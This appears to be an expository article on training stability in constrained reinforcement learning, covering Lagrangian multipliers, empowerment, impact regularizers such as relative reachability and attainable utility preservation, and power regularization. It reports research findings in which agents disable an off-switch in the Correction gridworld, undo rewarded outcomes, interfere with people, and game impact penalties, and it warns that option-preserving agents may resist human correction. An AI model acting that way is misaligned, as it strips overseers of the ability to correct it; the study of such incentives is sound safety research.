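# Training stability when a capability objective and an impact constraint pull against each other

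## Capability objectives, impact constraints and what stable training means

Reinforcement learning is machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. If the program could damage its surroundings, its designers may train it on two conflicting quantities. A capability objective is the quantity that training tries to increase, such as success at a task or influence over what happens next. An impact constraint requires the program's measured effect on its surroundings to stay at or below a stated limit. Training stability concerns whether gradient-based learning settles on behaviour that satisfies the constraint and still achieves something, and what happens during training. Most of the evidence comes from safe reinforcement learning, where researchers mostly train simulated robots to complete tasks while limiting specific kinds of harm.

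### Policy, return and cost

A standard test case comes from Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) introduced the set, and *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) later extended it. A small robot moves about a cluttered floor and earns a reward for entering a marked goal circle, with a bonus for progress toward it. Once it arrives, a new goal appears elsewhere while the rest of the layout stays the same. Fragile vases stand in the way. Every time step in which the robot touches or displaces a vase adds a cost of 1, and every other step adds 0. The layout changes at random between episodes (complete attempts at the task), so the robot cannot simply memorise a route. Reaching goals conflicts with avoiding vases because the shortest path to the next goal often runs through a vase, and a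 detour uses up time in which the robot could have reached another goal.

The robot's policy, written π, is the rule that turns what it senses into an action. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is computed by a neural network whose adjustable parameters, θ, determine the robot's behaviour. The network usually outputs probabilities, so the same policy may steer left one time and right another. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Because chance affects both the robot's actions and its surroundings, training aims to maximise the expected return J(π), which is the average return over all the episodes the policy could produce. The expected cost J_C(π) is the same average with costs in place of rewards.

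OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction for beginners, distinguishes a plain sum of rewards over a fixed number of steps from a discounted sum, which multiplies the reward at step t by γ^t, with γ below 1, so that later rewards count for less. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) points out that a cost limit has to be on the same scale as the cost it restrains. The right limit therefore depends on which sum is used. If the robot touches a vase in one step out of forty, a 1,000-step episode has a plain cost of 25, but with γ = 0.99 the discounted cost is only about 2.5, so a limit of 25 on the discounted cost would not restrain the robot.

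Policy gradient methods adjust θ in small steps in the direction that raises J fastest, and they estimate that direction from experience. The robot runs a batch of episodes. For each action it took, the algorithm computes the change to θ that would have made the action more probable, and weights this change by the return of the episode:

∇J(π_θ) = E[ R(τ) · Σ_t ∇log π_θ(a_t | s_t) ]

Here τ is an episode, R(τ) its return, and s_t and a_t the state and action at step t. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that the update makes actions that lead to high returns more probable and actions that lead to low returns less probable. The estimate is noisy because it averages over a finite batch of episodes instead of all possible ones. According to OpenAI's *Vanilla Policy Gradient*, the policy typically grows less random as training proceeds, which can trap it in a local optimum, where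 no small change improves its behaviour even though a very different policy would do better.

### The constrained problem

A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical description of a task like the robot's. It specifies the states, the actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the rewards and the starting conditions. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost function and a cost limit d, and poses the problem

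maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

Policies that meet the limit are called feasible. Ray and colleagues argue for this formulation partly on the grounds that safety requirements tend to have a saturation point, beyond which further reductions no longer make a system meaningfully safer. Under a limit of 25, a robot with an average cost of 25 and a robot with an average cost of 10 are equally acceptable, so they are ranked only by return. An impact regularizer instead subtracts impact from the objective in proportion to its size, so even the first contact with a vase lowers the score.

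The limit applies to the average across episodes, so a policy can satisfy it and still have bad episodes. For example, a policy with zero cost in nine episodes out of ten and a cost of 250 in the tenth satisfies a limit of 25. The plain average is still the usual choice, though Ray and colleagues list stricter alternatives, including a cap on the probability of exceeding some cost, a limit on the average over the worst fraction of episodes, and a separate limit for every state.

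J does not have to be a task score. It could be empowerment, the maximum information that an agent's choice of behaviour can carry about the future state, and the constrained problem would have the same mathematical form. The cost can also be defined in different ways. In the robot's case it counts only contact with vases, so scratching the floor adds nothing to it. A general impact measure, which compares the world with some baseline, is intended to count the scratch too.

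### A fixed weight and an adjusted one

A gradient method needs a single function to climb. The simplest candidate is a weighted sum,

J(π) − w·J_C(π),

in which the designer picks the penalty weight w before training and leaves it alone. With w = 0.4, each step of contact with a vase cancels 0.4 units of reward. The limit d appears nowhere in this expression. The designer has to guess a weight whose best policy happens to comply, and Ray and colleagues object that no one can check the guess before running the algorithm. A penalty that is too small produces unsafe behaviour, and one that is too severe may prevent the agent from learning anything. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving is worth the fines.

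The alternative is to choose the acceptable collision rate and let training find the fine. The Lagrangian does this:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ·(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The Lagrange multiplier λ is a penalty weight that changes during training. Policy updates increase L, while multiplier updates decrease it, which gives the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(J_C(π) − d)),

where η is a step size. Take d = 25 and η = 0.01. If the latest batch of episodes has an average cost of 35, λ rises by 0.1; if the average is 20, λ falls by 0.05.

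If w and λ are equal, the two methods push the policy the same way at any given moment, because the extra term λd does not depend on the policy. But λ changes during training, and this creates a feedback loop, since the policy responds to the multiplier and the multiplier responds to the policy's cost. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the target of this process in its usual form, as a minimum over λ of a maximum over policies. A solution is a saddle point, where changing the policy alone cannot raise the objective and changing λ alone cannot lower it. At that point, the cost either equals the limit or lies below it with λ at zero, because otherwise the update rule would still be changing λ.

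### What the multiplier measures

Suppose, for illustration, that the best return the robot can achieve at an average cost of c is 4√c, up to a cost of 100, where it ignores the vases altogether. This curve is a trade-off frontier, meaning that no policy has both a higher return and a lower cost than a policy on the curve. At a cost limit of 25, the best return is 20. Raising the limit by one unit, to 26, would raise the best return by about 0.4, to 20.4.

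At the saddle point, λ equals that exchange rate. If λ is smaller, additional contact with vases adds more return than the penalty subtracts, so the best response exceeds the limit and λ rises. If λ is larger, the policy gives up return to avoid contacts that the limit allows, and λ falls. The saddle-point value of λ is therefore the slope of the frontier at the limit, which is the return given up per unit of cost avoided there.

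*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) uses the slope of the frontier to measure how restrictive a limit is. Tightening the limit slightly reduces return much more where the frontier is steep than where it is flat. On the illustrative curve, the slope is 1 at a cost of 4 and 0.2 just below a cost of 100, so no single multiplier is right for the whole task. The multiplier also depends on the units of reward, since doubling every reward doubles the multiplier that the same limit requires.

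Small errors in a fixed weight can also change the cost substantially. On the same curve, a designer who wants a cost of 25 and guesses w = 0.3 instead of 0.4 gets a cost of about 44, while a guess of 0.5 gives 16. In a real task, the designer does not know the curve in advance. Spoor and colleagues cite a remark by Paternain and co-workers that finding the best multiplier can be as hard as solving the learning problem itself.

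The frontier describes the best policies at each cost, and a half-trained policy lies well below it. For example, a clumsy robot breaks vases and still reaches few goals. Training has to bring the policy up to the frontier and to the right place along it at the same time. The rate at which return trades off against cost may be very different early in training than at the end.

### Five failures under one name

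"Unstable" can describe at least five different problems in this kind of training, and a fix for one may not help with the others.

Oscillation means the cost repeatedly swings above and below the limit. When the cost is too high, λ rises, the policy shifts toward avoiding vases, and the cost drops below the limit. Then λ falls until contact with vases again gains the policy more reward than it loses to the penalty. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treat these swings as inherent in the ordinary multiplier update, and *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes them to the coupling between multiplier and policy. If the swings shrink, the run eventually settles. Damping is any change to the updates that makes the swings shrink faster.

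A run can overshoot, passing the limit or retreating further than necessary before it settles, without oscillating. The robot's cost might climb to 60 while λ is still close to zero, then come down to 25 and stay there. How the run behaves depends heavily on the starting value of λ. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that the agent may violate the constraint while it learns if λ is not large enough, and may learn too slowly if λ starts too large.

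Divergence is worse because the run never settles. The swings may widen with each cycle, or some quantity may grow without bound. An unattainable limit is enough to cause divergence. In Safety Gym, for example, moving obstacles called gremlins could run into even a parked robot. If no policy can bring J_C down to d, J_C − d stays positive and λ rises at every update until the capability objective has almost no weight in the gradient.

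Two training runs with identical settings but different random seeds can end with quite different policies, a failure that a single run cannot reveal. A seed is the number that starts the random number generator, and it can determine the initial network weights, the layouts and the sampled actions. *Learning When to Act* (2026) reports a Lagrangian baseline whose multiplier fails to hold the constraint across seeds. Averages hide this variation. If half the runs finish with a cost of 0 and the other half with a cost of 50, the mean is 25, which looks compliant even though no run finished near it.

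Finally, the policy can collapse to inaction, avoiding the penalty by doing little or nothing. A robot that stays where it starts has zero cost and almost zero return. On a graph, this run looks steadier than any of the others, so a low, steady cost is poor evidence of success unless the return is shown with it.

Training can collapse early even when the penalty weight is correct. With w = 0.4, the skilled policy on the illustrative frontier scores 20 − 0.4 × 25 = 10. An untrained robot that blunders about might collect a return of 1 and a cost of 10, for a score of −3. Standing still scores 0. The nearest improvement on blundering is therefore to stop moving, and a robot that has stopped moving gathers no experience from which to learn the skilled policy. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar account, in which heavy penalties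 early in training lead the agent to overestimate risk everywhere and stop exploring. Instead of standing still, the robot may also settle into shuttling between two safe squares. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a milder version, in which the policy is so cautious that it never reaches the goal.

### Violations before the end of training

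Many theoretical guarantees and headline scores concern the final policy. But if a robot learning on a real floor breaks vases in its first week, they stay broken however careful it later becomes. Stooke and colleagues mention wear on a robot's own parts and on its surroundings as harms that accumulate during training. They therefore apply the limit to every policy during training: maximise J(π_k) subject to J_C(π_m) ≤ d for every update m from 0 to k. This constraint is much harder to meet, and deep reinforcement learning usually can't meet it strictly. Mani and colleagues note that an agent with no prior information will probably violate the constraint while exploring, so both the violations during training and those expected of the final policy deserve attention.

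To measure the first of these, Ray and colleagues recommend the cost rate, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the total number of steps. They acknowledge that a run with a steady cost of 25 per episode has the same cost rate as one that alternates between 0 and 50, though the alternating run is clearly less desirable. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) proposes a complementary measure based on the longest unbroken sequences of costly steps. This measure distinguishes a robot that brushes against 25 vases in passing from one that pushes a single vase across the floor for 25 steps in a row.

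If all the training takes place in a simulator, the broken vases harm no one, so intermediate policies matter less. They still matter because developers normally deploy the last iterate, the policy held when training stops. If the cost is still oscillating at that point, whether the deployed robot satisfies the constraint depends on when someone ended the run.

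## How seeking influence conflicts with limiting impact

In Safety Gym, reaching goals conflicts with avoiding vases only because of where the vases are. If they were all in a corner, the robot could drive at full speed without touching one. An influence objective, which rewards an agent for control over what happens next, conflicts with an impact limit more directly, because both depend on how the agent's actions change the range of possible futures. How strongly they conflict depends on the formulas, especially on whether the impact measure penalizes gaining options, losing them, or both.

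### Empowerment

The main influence objective is empowerment. Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, define it in terms of skills. A skill Z is a label that selects one policy from a family, such as "go north" or "push the crate left". The agent starts in state s₀, picks a skill at random, follows it, and arrives at a future state S⁺. Empowerment is

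Emp(s₀) = max over p(z | s₀) of I(Z; S⁺ | s₀).

Here I is mutual information, the average number of bits an observer learns about which skill the agent was following from seeing only the future state. The maximum is over the agent's probabilities of picking each skill. In this version, the future state comes from a random time step, with nearer steps more probable. Some researchers fix the number of steps instead.

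If every skill leads reliably to its own end state, the agent does best to pick them equally often, and empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of end states. Four end states give 2 bits and sixteen give 4. Two skills that end in the same place count as one. Random events add nothing, because an outcome that depends on a coin flip carries no information about the skill. Bastankhah and colleagues give the example of an agent standing next to a door. The same actions bring the agent there whether the door is locked or open, but it has much more control over what happens next if the door is open.

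In a large environment no algorithm can search over all families of policies, so most methods raise a lower bound instead. They train a second network, the discriminator q_θ, which takes the starting state and the future state as input and outputs a probability for each skill. The bound is

I(Z; S⁺ | s₀) ≥ E[ log₂ q_θ(z | s₀, s⁺) − log₂ p(z | s₀) ].

With four equally likely skills, a discriminator that always assigns probability 1 to the correct skill gives a bound of 2 bits, which is the true value, while one that always assigns it probability 1/2 gives a bound of 1 bit. In practice, most methods fix the skill probabilities and train the policy and the discriminator together, so the policy earns reward for reaching states that identify the skill it was following.

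A reward of this kind can favour making lasting changes to the world. Suppose an agent has four skills that end in four different places, and it can also break a vase on the way to any of them. Because the vase can end up intact or broken, the number of distinguishable outcomes doubles to eight, so the ability to break it is worth one bit even though no task requires it. Bastankhah and colleagues, drawing on work by Eysenbach and co-workers, also note that the best set of skills contains only extreme policies, whose outcomes no mixture of other policies could reproduce.

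### Relative reachability and attainable utility

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) builds an impact regularizer from a baseline state s′ and a measure d of how far the actual state s deviates from it. At every step the agent receives its task reward minus w·d(s; s′), where w is the penalty weight. The task reward allows for intended effects. An agent must break eggs to make an omelette, and a large reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking them, but the few seconds saved by walking through a vase would not outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

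Their measure starts from how easily the agent can get from a state x to a state y:

Reach(x; y) = max over π of E[γ^N],

where N is the number of steps the journey takes. With γ = 1, this is simply the highest achievable probability of ever arriving. Relative reachability is then

d_RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ_y max(Reach(s′; y) − Reach(s; y), 0),

where |S| is the number of states in the environment. Only shortfalls count. If there are 100 states, and the agent can no longer reach 20 of those it could have reached from the baseline, the deviation is 0.2.

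A simpler measure, 1 − Reach(s; s′), depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline. It is at its maximum after any irreversible change, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is the same as for breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues compared this measure with relative reachability in a gridworld, a small simulated board of squares, where the agent has to push a box aside to reach its goal. Either route changes the board irreversibly, but the shorter one wedges the box in a corner permanently. Agents trained with the simpler measure took the shorter route, and agents trained with relative reachability took the longer one.

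Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces reachable states with auxiliary goals. The designer supplies N extra reward functions, often random ones. Q_i(s, a) is the highest discounted return that the agent could still achieve on auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s. If ∅ is the action of doing nothing, the agent's reward becomes

r_AUP(s, a) = r(s, a) − (w/N) · Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|.

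The agent earns nothing for achieving the auxiliary goals, which serve only to detect whether an action has changed what the agent could achieve. Some versions divide the penalty by the total attainable value after doing nothing, because the units of the auxiliary rewards are arbitrary. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the thesis that sets out the method, AUP produced conservative behaviour that preserved options in small gridworlds. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) extended it to larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, object that AUP offers no principled way to choose w for a desired level of safety.

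### A door and a bridge

An invented example shows where seeking influence and limiting impact agree and where they conflict. An agent's influence is measured by the number of states it can reliably reach in the next few steps, which is too short a time to both open a door and go through it. The agent can currently reach 4 states, or 2 bits. Opening the door would raise the number to 16 (4 bits), destroying a bridge would reduce it to 2 (1 bit), and walking in a circle would leave it at 4.

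Suppose the designers reward the change in empowerment, Δ, and use the size of the same change as the impact measure. The total is

Δ − w·|Δ|.

Destroying the bridge scores −1 − w, which is worse than walking in a circle at any weight. The two terms agree here because losing the bridge reduces influence and also counts as impact. Opening the door scores 2 − 2w, or (1 − w) times the gain in influence. The terms oppose each other exactly here because all of the influence gained also counts as impact. The best action is to open the door when w is below 1 and to walk in a circle when w is above 1, and no weight favours anything in between.

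In gradient-based training, the penalty in the robot and vases problem can push the policy in a new direction, toward a detour. In the door example, wherever the agent has gained empowerment, the gradient of the total is (1 − w) times the gradient of empowerment, so the penalty can shorten or reverse the policy's step but can't steer the policy toward a compromise. If w were a Lagrange multiplier drifting around 1, the policy would presumably alternate between gaining influence and giving it back, though this is inferred from the formula rather than measured.

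### How AUP departs from the example

AUP normally subtracts its penalty from a task reward, so the agent has a reason to open the door only if something useful lies behind it. The reward and penalty can still nearly cancel. The essay *Attainable Utility Preservation* describes a gridworld level called Correction, which shuts the agent down after two turns unless the agent first disables an off-switch. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the level, so the agent can no longer pursue the auxiliary goals. The scaled version of AUP penalizes this by about w, so the net reward for finishing the level is about 1 − w.

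Correction also reveals a gap in the comparison with doing nothing. Q_i(s, ∅) is the best the agent could achieve after waiting one step, when it can still disable the switch. Attainable value is therefore almost the same whether the agent disables the switch now or waits, so the agent disables it with almost no penalty. Comparing the results after several steps of waiting fixes this, because by then the agent that waited has been shut down. Opening a door that stays available would escape the penalty even under the longer comparison, since the agent could wait five steps and then open it. So AUP may penalize acquiring influence much less than the door example suggests, unless the opportunity is about to pass.

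AUP takes the absolute value of the change in attainable value for each auxiliary goal before averaging. If an action raises the attainable value of one goal by 3 and lowers that of another by 3, the average stays the same, but the penalty is 3w. The essay uses "power" for average attainable value over random goals and notes that the penalty is always at least as large as the change in power. It can be larger, so even walking in a circle may be penalized, because each step brings some goals closer and moves others further away.

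Attainable value also grows differently from bits as the number of reachable states rises. Suppose each auxiliary goal gives every state a random reward between 0 and 1, and the agent can go to the best state within reach and stay there. With n reachable states, the expected reward at the best one is n/(n + 1). Compared with leaving the door shut, opening it raises average attainable value from 0.80 to 0.94, a change of 0.14. Destroying the bridge lowers it from 0.80 to 0.67, a change of 0.13. This version of AUP would penalize the two actions almost equally, although opening the door adds 2 bits and destroying the bridge removes 1.

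A second door would take the agent from 16 reachable states to 64, adding another 2 bits but changing average attainable value by only 0.04. At w = 20, the penalty is about 2.8 for the first door, which exceeds the 2-bit gain, but only about 0.9 for the second. A fixed weight that restrains an agent with few options could therefore fail to restrain one that already has many. Judging by this arithmetic, the right weight would change as an influence-seeking agent became more capable, though no experiment has tested this.

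### Charging for gains, losses or both

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, tried AUP without the absolute value:

r(s, a) − (w/N) · Σ_i [Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)].

This version penalises gains in average attainable value. Because the sign survives, it also pays a bonus for losses.

The test used two gridworlds. In Options, the agent can wedge a crate in a corner on its way to the goal, and in Damage it can bump into a person pacing back and forth. Episodes lasted 20 steps, with 20 random auxiliary goals and w = 0.01. The scoring assumed that the designers reveal the true objective after ten steps, so it combined the return up to then with the best return the agent could still achieve. Across 1,000 random true objectives, ordinary attainable utility preservation (AUP) beat an agent trained on the task reward alone 780 times in Options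 but only 493 times in Damage. When the true objective rewarded the goal and punished the side effect, AUP scored much higher in both.

The variant without the absolute value learned the same policies as ordinary AUP. This is surprising, because wedging the crate lowers average attainable value and should earn a bonus under the formula. Turner and colleagues report the result in a short appendix without explaining it. The comparison covers only two small levels at a single weight, which is too little evidence to treat the two penalties as interchangeable.

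They would be very different with an influence objective. The table gives the total score for the earlier door and bridge examples at w = 1.5, using the change in empowerment as the capability objective and four ways of penalising that same change.

| Action | Change in empowerment (bits) | Penalise any change | Penalise gains, pay for losses | Penalise gains only | Penalise losses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
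| Open the door | +2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +2 |
| Destroy the bridge | −1 | −2.5 | +0.5 | −1 | −2.5 |
| Walk in a circle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the penalty term rewards losses, each action's total is (1 − w) times the change it causes, so above w = 1 the agent does best by destroying its own options. If the term penalizes only losses, as relative reachability does, there is no conflict over the door, and the agent opens it at any weight.

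Penalising only decreases removes the training problem, but it may also remove the protection the designers wanted. *Attainable Utility Preservation* reports that an agent penalised this way disables the off-switch in the Correction environment. Krakovna and colleagues found the same in their version of the off-switch test when the baseline was the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted. Penalties on decreases in reachability or attainable utility let the agent disable the switch, while penalties on any change did not. They add that penalising every change can also prevent an agent from making desirable ones.

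A theoretical result by Turner and colleagues helps explain why avoiding side effects and seeking influence overlap. In their model, the agent has to act without knowing its true objective until the designers reveal it. The best behaviour maximises a combination of expected reward now and the agent's ability to pursue a range of objectives later. Preserving its options leads the agent to avoid irreversible damage, but it also benefits from gaining more options. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent like this may prevent people who share its environment from correcting it.

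### What a measure based on empowerment would miss

The door example used empowerment as both the objective and the impact measure. Krakovna and colleagues considered impact measures based on empowerment, such as a penalty for any reduction in empowerment relative to the baseline, and found problems with them. Empowerment depends on how many outcomes the agent can choose between, not which ones. Suppose an agent takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt and puts a vase in its place, and the vase breaks at the end of the belt. The agent has lost some possible futures and gained others, so its empowerment could stay the same and the penalty would be zero. Relative reachability would register the loss, because it is measured separately for each state and newly reachable states don't offset lost ones.

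The other option is to reward high empowerment. This would discourage irreversible damage, but it would also encourage interference. If a person at the end of the belt is about to eat the sushi, the agent has a reason to take the dish away, because eating it would eliminate every future in which the dish still exists. Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to define an empowerment-based measure that avoids this incentive.

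Bits are also a poor guide to how much a change matters. A lamp switch and a lever that opens a dam can each at most double the number of outcomes an agent can choose between, so each can add up to one bit, whether or not people live below the dam.

Designers therefore have good reason not to measure impact by empowerment, so seeking influence and limiting impact are unlikely to be exact opposites in practice. With relative reachability or AUP, an influence-seeking agent could look for kinds of control that have little measured impact. Gradient-based training could then find compromises between the two goals. Some would be harmless, but others would rely on effects that the measure fails to detect.

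### Choosing a baseline

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the baseline in this literature is a reference point for measuring impact, not a standard of good performance. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) reviews the problems that each choice of baseline creates.

The simplest baseline is the starting state, which means every change counts against the agent, including changes made by other people. In the sushi gridworld of Krakovna and colleagues, agents with this baseline and either a relative reachability or an attainable utility penalty took a sushi dish off a conveyor belt before a person could eat it.

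The inaction baseline, the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted, removes that incentive but creates an incentive to undo the outcome the agent was rewarded for. Suppose the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. Agents trained with discounted relative reachability and this baseline collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which researchers call offsetting.

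AUP uses a stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. This penalizes each change only once, so the agent gains nothing by undoing a completed task. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the same baseline but penalizes only harmful changes. Lindner and colleagues object that offsetting the effects of an earlier action is sometimes useful. For example, an agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it before the wind knocks over a vase in the hall. A stepwise penalty that accounts for delayed effects includes the broken vase when the agent opens the door, and closing the door does not reduce the penalty.

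Both inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is safe. For an agent driving a car on a highway, doing nothing would probably cause a crash. Krakovna and colleagues add that if the baseline already includes a crash, the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car.

Lindner and colleagues also describe how the environment can cause collapse to inaction. In a chaotic system, even a small action eventually leads to a very different state, so every action looks like a large deviation. If the penalty weight is high, the agent does nothing, and if it is low enough to let the agent act, the penalty no longer prevents serious harm. More accurate predictions make this worse, because the agent foresees more of the consequences of acting and so measures a larger deviation.

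A better deviation measure would distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the mass of waste it produces. This penalty favours a reaction that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases more oxygen. Adjusting the penalty's weight does not solve this, since a high weight shuts the plant and a low one risks a toxic release. They also warn that lowering the weight in fixed steps can take the controller straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour.

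The baseline also affects how much influence an agent can gain for a given penalty. Suppose, in the door example, that training rewards the agent for its empowerment at every step instead of rewarding the change once. After the door opens, the agent receives 2 extra bits in each of the T remaining steps. A stepwise baseline subtracts 2w once, so opening the door increases the agent's total reward unless w reaches T, which could be 50 or 500. An inaction baseline subtracts 2w at every step, so the threshold for w returns to 1.

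This effect arose in Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, where episodes continued after the agent reached the goal, so it could collect reward many times for the same penalty. To compensate, they multiplied the task reward by 1 − γ, or 0.004.

The published gridworld results also depend on careful tuning. For each penalty in each environment, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that scored best on a hidden performance measure that included safety. This was a fair way to compare the penalties at their best, but a designer who doesn't know in advance which side effects to look for has no such score to use for tuning.

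### Penalising the power of other agents

The most developed experiments with a power penalty in deep reinforcement learning concern teams. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, penalise the power that an agent's teammates have over it, rather than the agent's own power. They define a teammate's power as the expected return the agent would lose if that teammate took the action most harmful to the agent for one time step. The agent maximises its task return minus w times this power, summed over the states it visits.

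In a simple two-player game from the paper, move X earns 3, but the other player can reduce that to 0. Move Y earns a guaranteed 2. If w is the weight on power regularization, X is worth 3 − 3w, so Y becomes the better move once w exceeds 1/3. Li and Dennis prove that for any weight there is an equilibrium in which every agent plays its best power-regularized response to the others.

"The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning" proposes two training algorithms. Sample Based Power Regularization (SBPR) replaces a teammate's action with a hostile one with probability w at each step, so the agent learns from occasional sabotage. Power Regularization via Intrinsic Motivation (PRIM) calculates at each step how much harm a hostile action would have done and subtracts w times that amount from the reward. PRIM needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state and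 try a different action.

Li and Dennis tested both in a version of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. Two agents make soup, one with onions and the other with tomatoes. They share a nearby pot, and each also has a private pot further away. The shared pot is faster, but a teammate can ruin the soup in it by adding the wrong ingredient.

At w = 0.25, agents trained only on the task averaged a reward of 104.9, and their teammates' power over them averaged 217 and 204. With PRIM, the reward fell by about 10 per cent, to 94.4, and the power figures fell by about 60 per cent, to 86 and 77. With SBPR, the reward was almost the same and the power figures were 118 and 71. Results varied considerably across the five trials, so the difference between the two algorithms is less certain than the improvement over task-only training.

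In a second version, mixing the wrong ingredients causes an explosion with a penalty of 100,000, and w is only 0.0001. PRIM reduced average power per agent from more than 100,000 to less than 140, again losing about 10 per cent of the reward. SBPR kept the full reward, but the combined power over the two agents was about 376,000, barely below the 382,000 of task-only training. With w at 0.0001 and 105 steps per episode, sabotage happens about once in 95 episodes, so the gradient estimate is very noisy.

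SBPR also needed extensive tuning in this version. Depending on the settings, agents either ignored power altogether or settled on an assembly line that avoided explosions but performed worse than PRIM's solution. Li and Dennis found that starting with an incompetent saboteur helped, because the agents could learn to cook before facing regular explosions. When they replaced it with one that interfered from the beginning, the average reward fell to 65.5 in three trials. This resembles the early collapse that heavy penalties can cause in safe reinforcement learning.

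In *The Power in Communication*, Piazza, Behzadan and Sarkadi (2024) extend the approach to messages. They measure how much an agent could lose by acting on a harmful message from a teammate.

These experiments show that deep reinforcement learning can trade reward against a measure of power. But the private pots gave the agents a way to reduce power while losing only a modest amount of soup. The penalty also did not limit an agent's own influence, and an agent can reduce its teammates' power over it by taking more control itself.

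### Experiments that pair influence with an impact penalty

A search of papers from 2025 onward found no training run that pairs an influence objective with a general impact regularizer. The search did not cover work on safe skill discovery, so such a run may exist. For now, predictions about how such a run would behave are inferences from the formulas and from experiments with task rewards.

Several recent papers come close to studying this conflict. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) includes a gridworld learning experiment, but the agent manages the power of the humans around it rather than its own. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) combines empowerment with a penalty in a theoretical analysis. The penalty applies to deviations from an optimal policy, so an agent could change the world a great deal without being penalized.

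*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses empowerment to evaluate agents and does not train them to increase it. The paper warns that optimising for empowerment can encourage unsafe exploration and gaming of the metric, and recommends pairing the measure with explicit safety checks.

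## Training with a fixed penalty weight

On the illustrative frontier 4√c, a weight of 0.4 gives the robot an average cost of exactly 25, and the designer's only difficulty is not knowing that weight in advance. Some problems have no suitable weight. Whether one exists depends on the shape of the trade-off frontier, and how hard it is to find depends on how sharply the trained behaviour changes with the weight.

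### When the right weight exists

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives a condition under which a fixed weight is sound. The problem is to minimise a loss f(x) while keeping g(x) at or below a limit. If both functions are convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the graph never passes below the graph, then there is a weight w for which the constrained solution also minimises f(x) + w·g(x). That weight is the Lagrange multiplier at the solution.

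At the constrained solution, the slope of f cancels the slope of g times the multiplier, so the weighted sum of f and g is flat there. The weighted sum is convex because f and g are convex and the weights are non-negative. A convex function has its minimum wherever it is flat, so the constrained solution minimizes the weighted sum.

The same result can be shown by plotting every policy with its cost on the horizontal axis and its return on the vertical axis. Policies with equal J − w·J_C lie on a line of slope w, and maximising this weighted sum means sliding the line upwards as far as it can go while still touching a policy. A frontier that bulges outwards, as 4√c does, has a tangent at every point, so for every cost limit some weight selects the best policy within it. If the frontier has a dent, the line in its final position can touch the edges of the dent but not the policies inside it,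 so no weight selects those policies.

A weighted sum reaches only the convex envelope of the frontier, the shape of a string stretched over the top of it. For this reason, *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) distinguishes the Pareto front, which is the whole trade-off frontier, from the convex hull, which contains only the policies that are best for some weighted sum.

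### A problem that no weight solves

Ramirez and colleagues work through a one-dimensional case, minimising cos x subject to sin x ≤ 0.5, with x between 0 and π/2. Over this range cos x falls and sin x rises, so the best choice is the largest x that the constraint allows. This is x = π/6, where sin x is 0.5 and cos x is about 0.87.

With a fixed penalty in place of the limit, training minimises cos x + w·sin x. The second derivative, −cos x − w·sin x, is negative, so the function is concave and its minimum is at one end of the range. The function equals 1 at x = 0 and w at x = π/2, so the two ends tie when w = 1. Any weight below 1 gives x = π/2, where sin x is twice the limit. Any weight above 1 gives x = 0, which satisfies the limit but has the largest loss in the range.

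Knowing the Lagrange multiplier does not help. Here it is 0.5/√0.75, or about 0.58. With that weight the sum is 1.15 at π/6, 1 at x = 0 and 0.58 at π/2, so the correct answer is the top of the hump and the worst point available. (An adjusted multiplier can still reach π/6, provided its updates are damped.)

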